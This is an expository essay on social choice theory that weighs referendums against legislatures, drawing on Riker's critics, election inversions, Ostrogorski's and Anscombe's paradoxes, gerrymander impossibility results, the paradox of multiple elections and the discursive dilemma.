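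Even if Riker was right about the 1860 presidential election, he found a fault in a kind of vote that he would keep. An argument against referendums would need examples from referendums.

### What a result can reveal

Riker is right that different voting rules can choose different winners, but Mackie reports that the common rules tend to agree when researchers apply them to real preferences. Dowding answers with an example adapted from Mackie in which five business lecturers and four teetotal theologians choose one drink for a reception. Under a Borda count with six drinks, coffee beats beer by 40 points to 25. If the organiser adds wine, gin, whisky and vodka, beer wins by 61 to 56, because the theologians must now rank beer above four drinks that they like even less. Dowding concludes that no ranking method measures how much the theologians mind. He would protect them by giving them a right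 to a drink they can have, rather than by looking for a better way to count votes.

May's theorem shows that a yes-or-no referendum avoids this problem, and Riker accepted that. But he denied that the answer revealed a popular will, because someone may have manipulated the vote. Mackie calls this a fallacy, since any one result may conceal manipulation without all of them doing so. Dowding compares Riker's reasoning to failing to hear one remark by his wife and concluding that he can never know what she has said. The argument is also hard to reconcile with Riker's other claims, because an agenda setter needs a good idea of what people want in order to manipulate them.

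An experiment by the economist Charles Plott and the lawyer Michael Levine, which Riker later repeated, suggested that a well-chosen agenda can lead a small group to the result that the agenda's author wants. But Riker admitted that strategic voting is unlikely in a large electorate, as the economist Pierre Lemieux notes in a sympathetic review for the Cato Institute (2021). Any manipulation of a referendum is therefore likely to happen before the vote, when someone writes the question or chooses the date. Letting citizens force a vote or propose a text weakens that power, though it passes some of it to whoever can afford to collect signatures.

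Riker was right that politicians also tend to read too much into two-option results. If 55% vote for a ferry over doing nothing, that is good evidence that most of those who voted prefer the ferry to doing nothing, but no evidence that they prefer it to a bridge. Still, knowing that most of those who voted prefer a law to the status quo is often enough to decide whether it should take effect.

### Does removing officials need a popular will?

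In *Democracy and Social Choice* (1986), the philosopher Jules Coleman and the political scientist John Ferejohn argued that Riker's argument also undermines his own defence of elections. Elections restrain officials only if those who govern badly are more likely to lose. If results are as arbitrary as Riker thought, there is little reason to expect this, so elections give officials no reason to govern well. Coleman and Ferejohn also suggested that voting might serve as evidence about which policy is right rather than as a measure of what people want, a kind of populism that Riker mostly did not address.

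Dowding defends Riker by arguing that "arbitrary" meant only that the result needn't reflect voters' true preferences, not that it was random. Elections can therefore restrain officials as long as bad conduct makes defeat somewhat more likely. That seems right for corruption and obvious incompetence, which most voters dislike. But it doesn't help with the disputed policies on which people call referendums, because voters disagree about what counts as governing badly.

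Ingham goes further and argues that Riker had the implication backwards. He imagines a country where only members of a privileged class stand for office, and they all share views that everyone else rejects. Voters can remove any officeholder, but the replacement will govern the same way. By Riker's definition, this is a fully working democracy. Explaining what is wrong with it requires the idea of policy responding to what citizens want, which Riker rejected.

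Direct democracy doesn't have this problem. If a law needs the consent of a majority of citizens, any majority can block it, even if their preferences form a cycle. Ingham compares citizens under direct democracy to a taxi driver and citizens under representative government to a passenger. The driver controls where the car goes even if he keeps changing his mind and drives in circles. The passenger controls it only if the driver responds to what the passenger wants, which makes no sense if the passenger has no consistent wishes.

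This is a strong reply to Riker, but it defends control rather than good decisions. Ingham accepts that cycles may make control less attractive, and the power to keep changing policy only to return to the starting point is a limited benefit. Still, the Swiss optional referendum gives citizens the popular veto that Riker said elections gave them, and a more precise one, because voters can reject a law they dislike without dismissing a government they otherwise support.

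Riker's argument counts against legislatures at least as strongly as against referendums. The order of votes and strategic voting both matter in parliaments, as they did for the three parties choosing a crossing. Members are also fewer and less varied than the electorate, so the uncovered set is likely to be larger for them than for the voters who chose them, as Mackie notes. A larger set gives an agenda setter more room to affect the result. Riker wanted limits on legislatures, including two chambers and decentralisation, and his followers studied how committees and rules of procedure produce stable decisions. But they do so partly by keeping some options from a vote, which gives whoever controls a committee the power that Riker feared.

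When majority preferences form a cycle, no option is best by the majority standard, as Patty and Penn observe in *Debates Surrounding Social Choice* (2015). Unlike Riker, they conclude in *Social Choice and Legitimacy* (2014) that because every choice sacrifices some reasonable criterion, a legitimate institution has to explain which trade-off it made and why, and that democratic institutions exist partly to do this. By that test a legislature has an advantage, because it can publish its reasons with its decision. A referendum produces only a count, although the campaign and the text of the law supply some reasons.

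### Which institutions can reveal a cycle?

In *Direct (Anti-)Democracy* (2012), the legal scholar Maxwell Stearns makes a better argument for legislatures than Riker does. He argues that legislatures can notice a cycle and decline to act, whereas appellate courts and plebiscites (his term for both initiatives and referendums) must give an answer. He doesn't claim that legislatures escape Arrow's theorem.

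A court can't refuse to decide a case properly before it, even if its members' views don't combine into a consistent position. In *McDonald v. City of Chicago* (2010), the plaintiff gave the US Supreme Court two constitutional arguments against the city's handgun ban. Four justices accepted only the argument from the due process clause, one accepted only the argument from the privileges or immunities clause, and four accepted neither. A majority therefore rejected each argument, the first by five to four and the second by eight to one, but the plaintiff won the case by five to four.

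A referendum question must also either pass or fail once it is on the ballot, and the totals don't show whether a majority would have preferred a third option. Legislators usually know a good deal about each other's views before the formal vote, so they can put a bill aside if there is no stable majority for any change. They can also bargain, which lets a minority with strong feelings about one issue get what it wants by conceding on others.

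| Institution | Must it decide? | Can it reveal a cycle? |
|---|---|---|
| Legislature | No, it can leave the status quo in place | Yes, mostly through informal talks |
| Appellate court | Yes, once a case is properly before it | Sometimes, when judges publish separate opinions |
| Plebiscite | Yes, once the question is on the ballot | Not with a single yes-or-no question |

Stearns makes inaction sound more neutral than it is. If the town's three voters discover their cycle and do nothing, they have still chosen one of the three options, and two of them would rather have a ferry. A legislature that puts a bill aside favours whoever likes the status quo. It also cannot put everything aside, because it has to pass a budget, and cycles are most likely in budget votes.

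A popular vote can also reveal a cycle if the ballot includes enough questions. On 28 November 2004 the Swiss canton of Bern held a referendum with several options under a new procedure, and the results showed a majority cycle. Bochsler (2009), in *The Marquis de Condorcet goes to Bern*, suspects that strategic voting produced the cycle and describes real cycles as rare. The limitation that Stearns identifies therefore comes mostly from the yes-or-no question.

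Stearns also objects that an initiative denies voters the option of leaving the matter to the legislature. Suppose 40% want a strict law, 25% want a mild one but prefer the strict law to nothing, and 35% want no law but prefer the mild one to the strict one. An initiative for the strict law passes with 65%, but 60% would have preferred the mild law that the legislature might have written. Stearns then constructs cycles between the initiative, a moderate law and no law. He admits that these require an odd ranking, such as opponents of any change preferring the strict law to the mild one because it would make a better campaign issue. The first example is more troubling, because the mild law is a Condorcet winner and the ballot leaves it out. The Swiss parliament's right to propose a rival text reduces this risk.

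The order of referendums can also decide their results. In Stearns's example, a state votes on allowing slot machines at a racetrack and on rezoning the area for the shops and restaurants that the slots need to survive. Suppose 40% want both, 15% want the slots but not the rezoning, 15% want neither but would accept the rezoning to protect public money if it already depended on the slots, and 30% always vote no.

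The same electorate passes both measures or neither, depending on which it votes on first. If the slots come first, they pass with 55% of the vote. The state commits the expected revenue to public programmes, and the rezoning then passes with 55% as well. If the rezoning comes first, it fails with 40%. The slots then look certain to fail, so the 15% who wanted only the slots vote no, and the slots fail with 40% too.

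Either pair of decisions is consistent, which is why Stearns thinks such sequences are hard to spot. But they don't always involve a cycle. In this case the first vote changes the facts, because once schools or hospitals depend on the revenue, rejecting the rezoning has worse consequences. A legislature that approved the slots in one session would face the same pressure in the next. But it could also decide both questions together, which voters can do only if whoever writes the ballot lets them.

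## Can representatives decide against the majority that elected them?

A legislature can settle connected questions together, but electing it loses some information about what voters want. A district sends one member to parliament whether it splits 51 to 49 or votes unanimously. Two-stage aggregation, which combines votes within districts or parties and then combines the results, therefore leaves out the size of each majority. As a result, a bill can pass in parliament and fail in a referendum even if every member votes as most of his or her constituents want.

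### Votes in districts

Suppose nine voters in three districts elect three delegates, and the only issue is whether to build a bridge.

| District | Voters for | Voters against | Delegate's vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 2 | 1 | for |
| Centre | 2 | 1 | for |
| South | 0 | 3 | against |
| Total | 4 | 5 | 2 for, 1 against |

Five of the nine voters oppose the bridge, but the delegates approve it two to one. The opponents fall one vote short of a majority in two districts and have more votes than they need in the third.

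The result depends on the boundaries. In the town of 1,000 voters, a council of ten delegates matched the referendum because six of the wards lay on the west bank. If the wards straddled the river, six of them could each contain 60 voters from the east and 40 from the west. The other four would hold the remaining 40 easterners and 360 westerners, and the council would approve the bridge six to four. The usual name for drawing boundaries to get a result like this is gerrymandering. (Here it would happen to produce the better decision by the welfare standard.)

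The smallest minority that can win is easy to work out. With 2k + 1 districts of 2m + 1 voters each, a side needs k + 1 districts and m + 1 votes in each of them, so its share of all the votes is

(k + 1)/(2k + 1) × (m + 1)/(2m + 1).

With nine voters in three districts of three, four-ninths of the voters (2/3 × 2/3) can elect a majority of the representatives. With 101 districts of 1,001 voters, 25.3% can. As the numbers of districts and voters grow, the majorities needed within each district and across districts both approach a half, so the share of voters needed approaches a quarter but stays above it. If the majority party first votes among its own members and then votes as a bloc, just over an eighth of the voters can be enough.

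Real elections rarely come near this. Felsenthal and Miller (2015), in *What to Do About Election Inversions Under Proportional Representation?*, describe most reversals, which they call election inversions, as happening in close elections. In Britain in 1951, the Conservatives and their allies won 321 seats to Labour's 295, with about 230,000 fewer votes than Labour. In 2000, George W. Bush won the US presidency with 271 of the 538 electoral votes, although Al Gore won about half a million more popular votes. Felsenthal and Miller estimate that inversions occur in a few per cent of all elections under such systems, and in 10–15% of two-party elections in which the winner gets no more than 51% of the vote.

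Friedman (2024), in *Rule of the Fewer*, reports a higher rate of inverted elections, with 53 of 679 (7.8%) in 28 democracies between 1900 and 2022, and 26 of 529 since 1945. But Friedman counts an election as inverted whenever some party outside the new government won more votes than all the governing parties combined, which often has little to do with districts. In Denmark in 1990, the Social Democrats won 37.4% of the vote and stayed out of office, while two parties with a combined 31.8% governed because several smaller parties preferred them.

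The cases closest to the nine-voter example are the ones that Friedman calls necessary, where the seats left no realistic alternative. There have been 13 since 1900, all after 1945, in Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States. That is about 2.5% of the post-war elections. This share is slightly high, because Australian voters rank the candidates, and the 2022 election there counts as an inversion only on first choices.

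*Inversions in US Presidential Elections* (Geruso, Spears and Talesara, 2022) estimates that the candidate with fewer votes will win about 40% of presidential races decided by less than one percentage point, and that this has hardly changed since the early 1800s. The paper counts four elections won by the candidate with fewer votes, in 1876, 1888, 2000 and 2016. Only in 1876 did the losing candidate have an outright majority. According to *Exploring Unpopular Presidential Elections* (2012), Samuel Tilden won 51% of the popular vote but lost to Rutherford Hayes by 184 electoral votes to 185, after a special commission ruled on disputed returns. In the other three elections, as in Britain in 1951, the losing side had the most votes but less than half of them.

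Felsenthal and Miller write that inversions have never caused a crisis of legitimacy, although a run of them around 1980 helped persuade New Zealand to change its electoral system. But Friedman found in surveys from Canada and the United States that inversions weakened support for democracy among people who had voted for the losing side.

Proportional representation makes reversals smaller but doesn't eliminate them. Seats come in whole numbers, so with three or more parties, a coalition with slightly under half the votes can win slightly over half the seats. Electoral thresholds can cause larger reversals. In Germany in 2013, the Christian Democrats and their Free Democrat partners won 46.3% of the vote, against 42.8% for the three parties to their left. But the Free Democrats missed the 5% threshold and lost all their seats, which gave the left-wing parties a majority in parliament. Those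 parties didn't govern together because the Left Party was unacceptable as a coalition partner.

A minority of voters can't override the majority in a referendum decided by a single national count. Even the Swiss double majority lets a minority block a constitutional change but not impose one.

### Parties and bundles of issues

Even without districts, a vote for a party combines many issues into one choice. Suppose five voters are considering a library, a swimming pool and a night bus. Party X opposes all three and party Y supports all three. Each voter picks the party they agree with on more of the projects.

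| Voter | Library | Pool | Night bus | Votes for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greta | yes | no | no | X |
| Hans | no | yes | no | X |
| Ida | no | no | yes | X |
| Jonas | yes | yes | yes | Y |
| Klara | yes | yes | yes | Y |
| Majority | yes | yes | yes | X |

X wins the election three to two, although on every project three of the five voters support Y's position. This is Ostrogorski's paradox, named after the political scientist Moisei Ostrogorski, who wanted to replace permanent parties with leagues that would each campaign on a single issue. In the simplest form, according to *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory* (2014), the winning party takes the minority side on most issues. The table shows the stronger form, in which it takes the minority side on all of them.

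If the town holds a referendum on each project instead, all three pass. But then Greta, Hans and Ida are each outvoted on two of the three, so most voters lose on most projects. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe drew attention to this possibility in 1976. Constantinescu and Wattenhofer (2023), in *Computing the Best Policy That Survives a Vote*, point out that the table could also describe three government posts. One party wins all three if voters fill each post separately, but the other party wins them if voters choose a single-party government.

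The example of these five people therefore raises an objection to both systems, but the objections aren't equally strong. The referendums match a voter's wishes in 9 cases out of 15, and X's programme does so in only 6. Following the majority on each issue always gives the highest number of matches, so if every project matters equally to everyone, the referendums do better by the welfare standard. X's programme gives three people their way twice instead of once, but leaves Jonas and Klara with nothing they wanted.

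X would also lose to a promise to build only the library, by three votes to two, with Greta, Jonas and Klara voting for the library. The full set of projects would then beat the library alone by two to one, with Hans and Ida indifferent, and X's programme beats the full set. This is a majority cycle among packages. Baharav, Constantinescu and Wattenhofer (2025), in *Condorcet Winners and Anscombe's Paradox Under Weighted Binary Voting*, prove that if voters agree on how important each issue is, only a package that follows the majority on every issue can be a Condorcet winner. Any other package loses to a version of itself that switches to the majority's side on one more issue. Under that condition, if X beats the majority's package, every package loses to some other.

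The paradox also disappears if people care enough about their favourite project. If the library matters more to Greta than the pool and the bus put together, she votes for Y, and Y wins.

Large enough majorities can rule out these paradoxes. Anscombe's paradox requires more than half of the voters to each lose on more than half of the issues, so losing votes must make up more than a quarter of all votes, by the same half-of-a-half calculation that set the limit for districts. It therefore can't happen if the majorities average at least three-quarters, a result the mathematician Carl Wagner called the rule of three-fourths. Baharav and colleagues prove a similar rule for Ostrogorski's paradox, which can't happen if every issue has a majority of at least three-quarters and voters agree on how much each issue matters.

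On the Swiss ballot of November 2026, the winning sides averaged about 57%, which is too small a majority for Wagner's rule to exclude Anscombe's paradox on that day. The published totals can't show whether the paradox happened, because they don't record how each person answered across all the questions.

Agreement between voters also helps prevent Anscombe's paradox. Constantinescu and Wattenhofer cite a proof by Gilbert Laffond and Jean Lainé that the paradox can't occur if every pair of voters disagrees on less than about 41% of the issues. Greta and Jonas exceed that limit because they disagree on two out of three.

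Laffond and Lainé also found a condition that works like single-peaked preferences. The condition is that the issues can be ordered, with some reworded as their opposites if necessary, so that every voter says yes to an unbroken run of issues starting from one end. Ostrogorski's paradox then can't occur, again provided that voters agree on the issues' importance. The condition is plausible for a series of questions about how strict a gun law should be, since someone who accepts a strict rule will usually accept the milder ones, but not for a library, a pool and a bus.

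When the paradox does occur, there is always a compromise. Constantinescu and Wattenhofer prove that some package agrees with the majority on more than half of the issues and has at least as many supporters as opponents, where a supporter is someone who agrees with most of the package. Unless voters are evenly divided on every issue, some such package has strictly more supporters. In the town, building only the library and the pool is such a package. Everyone except Ida agrees with two of its three decisions, and Ida agrees with none. A council could reach this result by bargaining, but voters who answer three separate questions have no way to coordinate on it.

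### Could a better rule make boundaries irrelevant?

In 2008 the economist Christopher Chambers made this question precise with a condition he called representative consistency. Suppose any group is divided into blocks in any way. The voting rule is applied within each block, every member's view is replaced with the block's result, and the rule is applied again to the whole group. The outcome must be the same as if the rule had been applied once to everyone's own views.

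Majority rule fails this test. Four of the nine voters in the first example wanted a bridge, and they won when the districts divided them 2, 2 and 0. If the districts divide them 2, 1 and 1, they lose. Any rule that treats voters alike, treats options alike and lets two votes beat one also fails. Under either map, one side wins two of the three districts, so replacing each district's votes with three for its winner gives six votes against three. Six against three must go the same way as two against one, because it can be divided into three blocks of two against one. The rule therefore picks opposite winners for the same nine people, depending on the map.

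Chambers studied rules in which each person votes for one option. He proved that if such a rule meets representative consistency, treats voters alike and respects unanimous votes, its result can depend only on which views are present, not on how many people hold each one.

Mori (2026), in *The Impossibility of a Gerrymander-Proof Representative Democracy*, extended this work to rankings. Mori proved that with four or more options, no social welfare function satisfies all of the following:

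- Representative consistency.
- Weak Pareto, which is the Pareto condition from Arrow's theorem.
- Anonymity: the result depends on which rankings people submit, and not on who submits them.
- Neutrality: the rule favours no option, so if the options swap places in everyone's ranking, they swap places in the result.

The theorem allows ties in both individual and group rankings, and infinitely many options. The rule must give a result for every finite group drawn from a countably infinite population, one whose members could be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on without end. This is an idealisation that the proof needs because it relies on Chambers's theorem. Unlike Arrow, Mori doesn't assume independence of irrelevant alternatives.

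With three options or fewer, two rules survive, but neither is practical. One gives first place to every option that anyone ranks first, then removes those options and repeats the process for second place, and so on. The other works the same way from the bottom up. With two options, both rules declare a tie unless everyone agrees, so a single dissenter among a million voters can prevent a decision.

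Even these rules break down with four options. Suppose three voters rank options A to D as follows.

| Voter | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | D | C |
| 2 | A | C | B | D |
| 3 | B | A | C | D |

The top-down rule, applied to all three voters at once, puts A and B joint first and C and D joint second, since voter 1 prefers D to C and the others prefer C to D. If voters 1 and 2 first form a block, the block ranks A first, B and C joint second and D last. This ranking no longer reflects voter 1's preference for D over C, so C finishes above D when the block's ranking is combined with voter 3's.

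Mori also considered voters with preferences over lotteries, which provide richer information. For example, a voter might prefer a guaranteed ferry to an even chance of a bridge or nothing. If these preferences follow expected utility theory, they show how close each voter rates the ferry to the bridge. The impossibility is worse in this setting because it arises with only three options and no longer requires an infinite population.

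Comparing utility between people would solve the problem, but expected utility theory doesn't allow it. If the councillors could add up what the bridge was worth to each voter in francs, they would get the same total however they drew the wards. An ordinary member of parliament can't pass on such a total, because he or she has one vote, for or against.

Arrow's theorem applies to both systems, but Mori's is a problem specifically for two-stage ones. A single national count has no internal boundaries to manipulate, and the Borda count, for example, meets the other three conditions. Still, representative consistency is a demanding condition, because it requires the same result under every conceivable division of the voters, including divisions that no boundary commission would draw. Some divisions also do no harm. If all the members of each block have the same ranking, as in a party whose supporters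 agree on everything, combining their rankings into one loses no information.

### Electing a plan in advance

Elected politicians make choices that hadn't come up when they were elected. *Representative Democracy and the Implementation of Majority-preferred Alternatives* (Baldiga, 2012) studies whether this alone can lead representative and direct democracy to different decisions. It models direct democracy as a majority vote on every pair of options, and covers only populations in which these votes produce no cycle, so that the majority has a consistent ranking. In its model of representative democracy, each candidate has a ranking of all the options and must follow it whenever a choice arises. Voters prefer the candidate who agrees with them on more pairs.

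This is close to the best case for representation, because there are no districts, candidates keep their promises, and both systems use the same information about what people want. Baldiga counts candidates as electable if they are in the uncovered set, which here consists of candidates instead of policies.

| Number of options | Is the candidate with the majority's ranking electable? | Can other candidates be electable too? |
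|---|---|---|
| 3 | Always | No |
| 4 | Always | Yes |
| 5 to 9 | Unknown | Yes |
| 10 or more | Not always | Yes |

Baldiga illustrates the problem with a community of 19,000 people that can afford five projects, including a new school and a road repair. Of these people, 9,000 want all five projects. The other 10,000 fall into five groups of 2,000, and each group wants one project and opposes the rest. If the community votes on the projects separately, each passes by 11,000 to 8,000. But a candidate who supports all five loses by 10,000 to 9,000 to one who opposes all five, because each of the smaller groups agrees with the opponent on four of the five projects.

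A candidate who backed any two projects would also beat the one who opposed everything, by 9,000 to 6,000 with 4,000 people indifferent, and would beat the one who supported everything by 10,000 to 9,000. So the community would probably get some of the projects it would have approved in referendums, but not all of them.

The example for ten options has the same structure. Everyone agrees on 40 of the 45 possible pairs, and people disagree on the other five. Just under half hold the majority's ranking. The rest divide into five groups, each agreeing with the largest group on one disputed pair and disagreeing on the other four. All five groups prefer a candidate who takes the minority side on every disputed pair to one who holds the majority's ranking, and together they have the votes to elect the minority-side candidate.

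Baldiga found a condition that prevents representatives from deciding against the majority that elected them. The majority's candidate stays electable if, for any set of five or more pairs of alternatives, less than half of the population disagrees with the majority on at least half of those pairs. The condition fails when a large, fairly united part of the population holds views far from the majority's.

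Whether this outcome is a failure depends on the standard. It is bad for congruence, since a majority would reject some of the decisions if it voted on each one separately. But more than half of the voters prefer the winning candidate to one who always follows the majority. Baldiga compares the outcome to the bargains legislators make when they trade votes. If voters can challenge single decisions through a referendum or an initiative, they can undo that bargain, and the smaller groups go back to losing most of the time.

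The model also assumes that voters give every pair equal weight. If each smaller group cared more about its own project than about stopping the other four, the candidate who supported all five would win easily.

Representatives can also serve their own interests. Nunley (2026), in *Democracy on Rugged Landscapes*, simulated this with 100 citizens who live under the same 25 laws and each have 25 fixed traits. A citizen's gain from a law depends on the other laws and the citizen's traits, according to randomly generated payoffs. In each round, five randomly chosen citizens stand for election and propose changes to four laws. On a moderately complex set of laws, the average payoff was 3.45 when candidates proposed what was best for the citizens most like them and 2.04 when they proposed what was best for themselves. On the most complex set, the averages were 1.82 and 0.78. The gap disappeared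 when laws affected everybody alike, since candidates who served themselves then served everyone. Nunley calls the self-interested candidates "trustee-like", but Burke's trustee was supposed to use his judgement for his constituents' benefit, so the result isn't evidence against such trustees. It also doesn't show that direct democracy would do better, because when the simulated citizens decided for themselves, they voted on only two laws at a time.

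## Can voters decide connected questions one at a time and stay consistent?

Voting on each policy separately avoids the bundling that let party X win an election with three unpopular positions. It works best when a voter's answer to one question doesn't depend on the answers to the others. A voter may want longer prison sentences only if the state also builds more prisons, and a ballot with two yes-or-no questions doesn't let the voter express this condition.

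### Three projects and one budget

Lena, Max and Nora live in a town that is voting on a market hall, a theatre and an ice rink. Lena would gain 3,000 francs each from the hall and the theatre, and 1,000 from the rink. Max would gain 3,000 each from the hall and the rink, and 1,000 from the theatre. Nora would gain 3,000 each from the theatre and the rink, and 1,000 from the hall. The town can pay for two projects out of its savings, but building all three would cost each voter 10,000 francs in extra tax.

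Each voter would gain 6,000 francs if the town built their favourite pair and lose 3,000 if it built everything, which is the worst of the eight possible results for all of them. Each votes for their favourite pair.

| Voter | Market hall | Theatre | Ice rink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lena | yes | yes | no |
| Max | yes | no | yes |
| Nora | no | yes | yes |
| Majority | yes | yes | yes |

All three projects pass two to one, so the town gets the package that everybody ranks last. (This differs from Anscombe's paradox, because each voter is on the winning side in two votes out of three.)

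Lena would vote differently if she knew how the others were voting. The rink will pass without her, so she should vote against either the hall or the theatre. But if all three voters reason this way, the town may build nothing. If Lena votes only for the hall, Max only for the rink and Nora only for the theatre, each project gets one vote and fails. The best vote on one issue depends on how the others turn out, which Ahn and Oliveros (2010) call the political exposure problem in *Combinatorial Voting*.

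The problem arises because Lena's preferences are nonseparable, meaning that whether she wants at least one proposal to pass depends on what happens to the others. She wants the rink if the town builds only one of the other projects, but not if it builds both. Lacy and Niou (2000), in *A Problem with Referendums*, show that when some voters have preferences like these, separate majority votes can miss a Condorcet winner, a package that beats every other one head to head. They can also pick a Condorcet loser, which loses to every other package head to head, or even a package that every voter ranks last. The paper supports this with a three-issue example in which everyone ranks the result last, and with a real case from a vote on the internet.

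If every voter's preferences are separable, voting question by question selects a Condorcet winner whenever one exists, according to the textbook chapter *Trouble in Direct Democracy*, but one may not exist. Suppose instead that each voter gains 2,000 francs from each of two projects and loses 5,000 from the third, whatever else the town builds. The votes are the same as before and all three projects pass, leaving everyone 1,000 francs worse off than if the town had built nothing.

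Özkal-Sanver and Sanver (2003), in *Ensuring Pareto Optimality by Referendum Voting*, proved that with three or more proposals, no method that treats voters alike and decides each proposal separately by the same rule can rule out a result that every voter would exchange for another. With two proposals and an odd number of voters, majority rule can, because any two majorities share at least one voter, who gets exactly what he or she voted for and so would refuse the exchange. With three proposals, the majorities may have no voter in common.

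### A winning combination that nobody chose

The combination of results that wins can be the one that the fewest people voted for. *The paradox of multiple elections* (Brams, Zwicker and Kilgour, 1998) gave this paradox its name. An earlier version by Brams, Kilgour and Zwicker gives an example about elections to three offices, which works equally well for three propositions. In it, 13 people vote as follows.

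| Proposition A | Proposition B | Proposition C | Voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | 3 |
| no | yes | no | 3 |
| no | no | yes | 3 |
| yes | yes | no | 1 |
| yes | no | yes | 1 |
| yes | no | no | 1 |
| no | no | no | 1 |
| no | yes | yes | 0 |

A fails by seven votes to six, while B and C pass by the same margin. This is the only combination that no voter supported. It could still be the second choice of many of these voters, so the result isn't necessarily bad.

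Condorcet's cycle is a case of the same paradox. Suppose Anna, Bruno and Carla answer three questions: is the bridge better than the ferry, is the ferry better than having neither, and is having neither better than the bridge? Each says yes to a different pair of questions, as Lena, Max and Nora did. Majorities say yes to all three, which no consistent person could do. Brams and colleagues proved that every majority cycle produces the paradox in this way.

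They also found the paradox on real ballots. In November 1990 California had 28 statewide propositions, and none of the roughly 1.8 million voters in Los Angeles County was on the county's winning side in all of them. That isn't surprising, because there were 268 million possible combinations of yes and no. A smaller group makes a better test, and in *How Should Voting on Related Propositions Be Conducted?*, Brams, Kilgour and Zwicker examined three environmental measures that would have let the state borrow money for redwood forests, water projects and parks. The county's voters approved the forest and park measures and rejected the water measure. Only 5.9% had voted for that combination, while 25.8% had supported all three and 25.3% had opposed all three.

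Brams and colleagues consider the result a dubious compromise and would have preferred counting support for whole packages, which would have passed all three measures. Their argument is convincing only if voters saw the measures as linked, and plenty of people could reasonably like redwoods and parks but not reservoirs. If voters didn't see them as linked, the water measure's narrow defeat, by 43.8% to 42.2%, means that more of them wanted forests and parks alone than all three.

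Linked preferences would be very common if voters ranked packages at random. With two propositions, 8 of the 24 possible rankings are separable, and with three, 384 of 40,320 are, or less than 1%. As with cycles, real preferences aren't random, so these figures probably exaggerate the problem a good deal. Linked preferences are most likely when several measures draw on the same money. A voter may like each of several bond issues but fear that passing all of them would damage the state's credit rating. Brams and colleagues say North Carolina's voters faced this dilemma in 1993.

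### Voting on the reasons or on the conclusion

Majorities can also contradict themselves about matters of judgement. Suppose Lena, Max and Nora agree that the town should build a theatre if, and only if, it needs one and can afford one.

| Person | Is it needed? | Is it affordable? | Should the town build it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lena | yes | yes | yes |
| Max | yes | no | no |
| Nora | no | yes | no |
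| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each voter's answers are consistent, but the majority's answers contradict each other. List and Pettit (2002) call this the discursive dilemma in *Aggregating sets of judgments*. Legal scholars had already noticed it in courts with several judges. The reverse happened in the US Supreme Court's handgun case, where the plaintiff won even though a majority rejected each of the two arguments for that side.

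List and Pettit proved that no better way of counting would solve the problem in general. Their theorem covers any group of two or more people who judge at least two separate claims, such as "it is needed" and "it is affordable", along with the claim that both are true and the denial of that claim. No rule for turning individual judgements into group judgements meets all of these conditions:

- The rule works for every combination of complete and consistent individual judgements.
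- It treats all members alike.
- The group's answer to each question depends only on the members' answers to that question, and in the same way for every question. List and Pettit call this systematicity.
- The group's answers are complete and consistent, and the group accepts whatever follows from them.

The proof is short for three people. If the rule treats all members alike and all questions alike, the group's answer to a question can depend only on how many people say yes. The group must accept either a claim or its denial, but not both, so a two-to-one split must always go to the majority or always go to the minority. The table rules out always following the majority. Suppose instead that the minority always wins, and that Lena now thinks the theatre is needed but unaffordable, Max thinks it is affordable but not needed, and Nora thinks it is neither. The group must then say that the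 theatre is both needed and affordable, and so that the town should build it, although all three people say it shouldn't. Because the rule treats all questions alike, it must reverse every unanimous opinion. But then if everyone thinks the theatre is needed but unaffordable, the group will say that it isn't needed and that the town should build it, which is inconsistent.

As with Arrow's theorem, majority voting avoids the problem if people's opinions are similar enough in structure. List (2002), in *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions*, proved that majority answers are consistent if the members can be lined up so that, on every question, everyone who says yes is on one side and everyone who says no is on the other. With an odd number of people, the majority then agrees with the person in the middle on every question. If Nora had thought the theatre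 neither needed nor affordable, the line would run Lena, Max, Nora, and the group would adopt Max's answers.

When opinions don't line up like this, a group has to choose between voting on the reasons and voting on the conclusion. If Lena, Max and Nora vote on the reasons and let the conclusion follow, the town builds the theatre, but if they vote on the conclusion, it doesn't. Voting on the reasons makes the decision easier to explain, but it can produce a result that nobody wants. In an example from List and Pettit, three workers who own a company consider giving up a pay rise to buy a safety device. One thinks the danger isn't serious, another thinks the device wouldn't work, and the third thinks they can't afford the loss. Two of the three reject each objection, so a vote on the reasons would make them give up the pay rise even though all three oppose doing so.

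Voting on the reasons also encourages people to misreport their views. Max opposes the theatre and could stop it by falsely claiming that it isn't needed. If the group votes on the conclusion instead, he can just vote no, but the group then rejects a theatre that most members think is needed and most think is affordable. A group can also keep its conclusion and overrule the majority on one of the reasons, but then someone has to choose which reason.

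Voters in a referendum decide only the conclusion, so a single vote can't be inconsistent in this way, but the dilemma returns as decisions accumulate. List and Pettit imagine a party whose members vote in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence, and then have to decide in September whether to cut other spending. Swiss voters got into a similar position when they voted on the extra pension payment and the tax to fund it. Those two votes are compatible if most people wanted the money to come from somewhere else, but there was no vote on where it should come from.

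### What a legislature can do

Members of a legislature know the result of one vote before they take the next, and they can amend a proposal or combine it with others. A council made up of Lena, Max and Nora could see that it was about to build all three projects and would unanimously agree to drop one. It might then argue for months over which one to drop, since its preferences among the three possible pairs could form a cycle, but any pair would be better than building all three.

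Lacy and Niou find that voting in sequence and trading votes both prevent a group from picking a Condorcet loser (an option that would lose to every other in a head-to-head vote) or a package that everyone likes least. Since both are easier in a legislature, they conclude that referendums let more people take part in decisions but lower the quality of their participation. That seems right for linked questions, but it is no reason to keep a self-contained question off the ballot.

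Legislatures can still pass combinations of measures that few members voted for. In 1993 the US House of Representatives passed both President Clinton's budget and the North American Free Trade Agreement, although only 18% of members voted for both. The members at least knew the budget had passed when they voted on the trade agreement three months later.

Econlib's *Simple Majority Voting*, a chapter from a 1962 book by Buchanan and the economist Gordon Tullock, explains why voters in a referendum can hardly trade votes. A voter doesn't know which questions will come up later, has too few votes to offer, and can't check in a secret ballot whether the other side kept its promise. The chapter describes 100 farmers who share the cost of their local roads, each of which serves only four or five of them. The farmers reject every repair when they vote on each one separately, but they get the roads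 repaired by trading votes.

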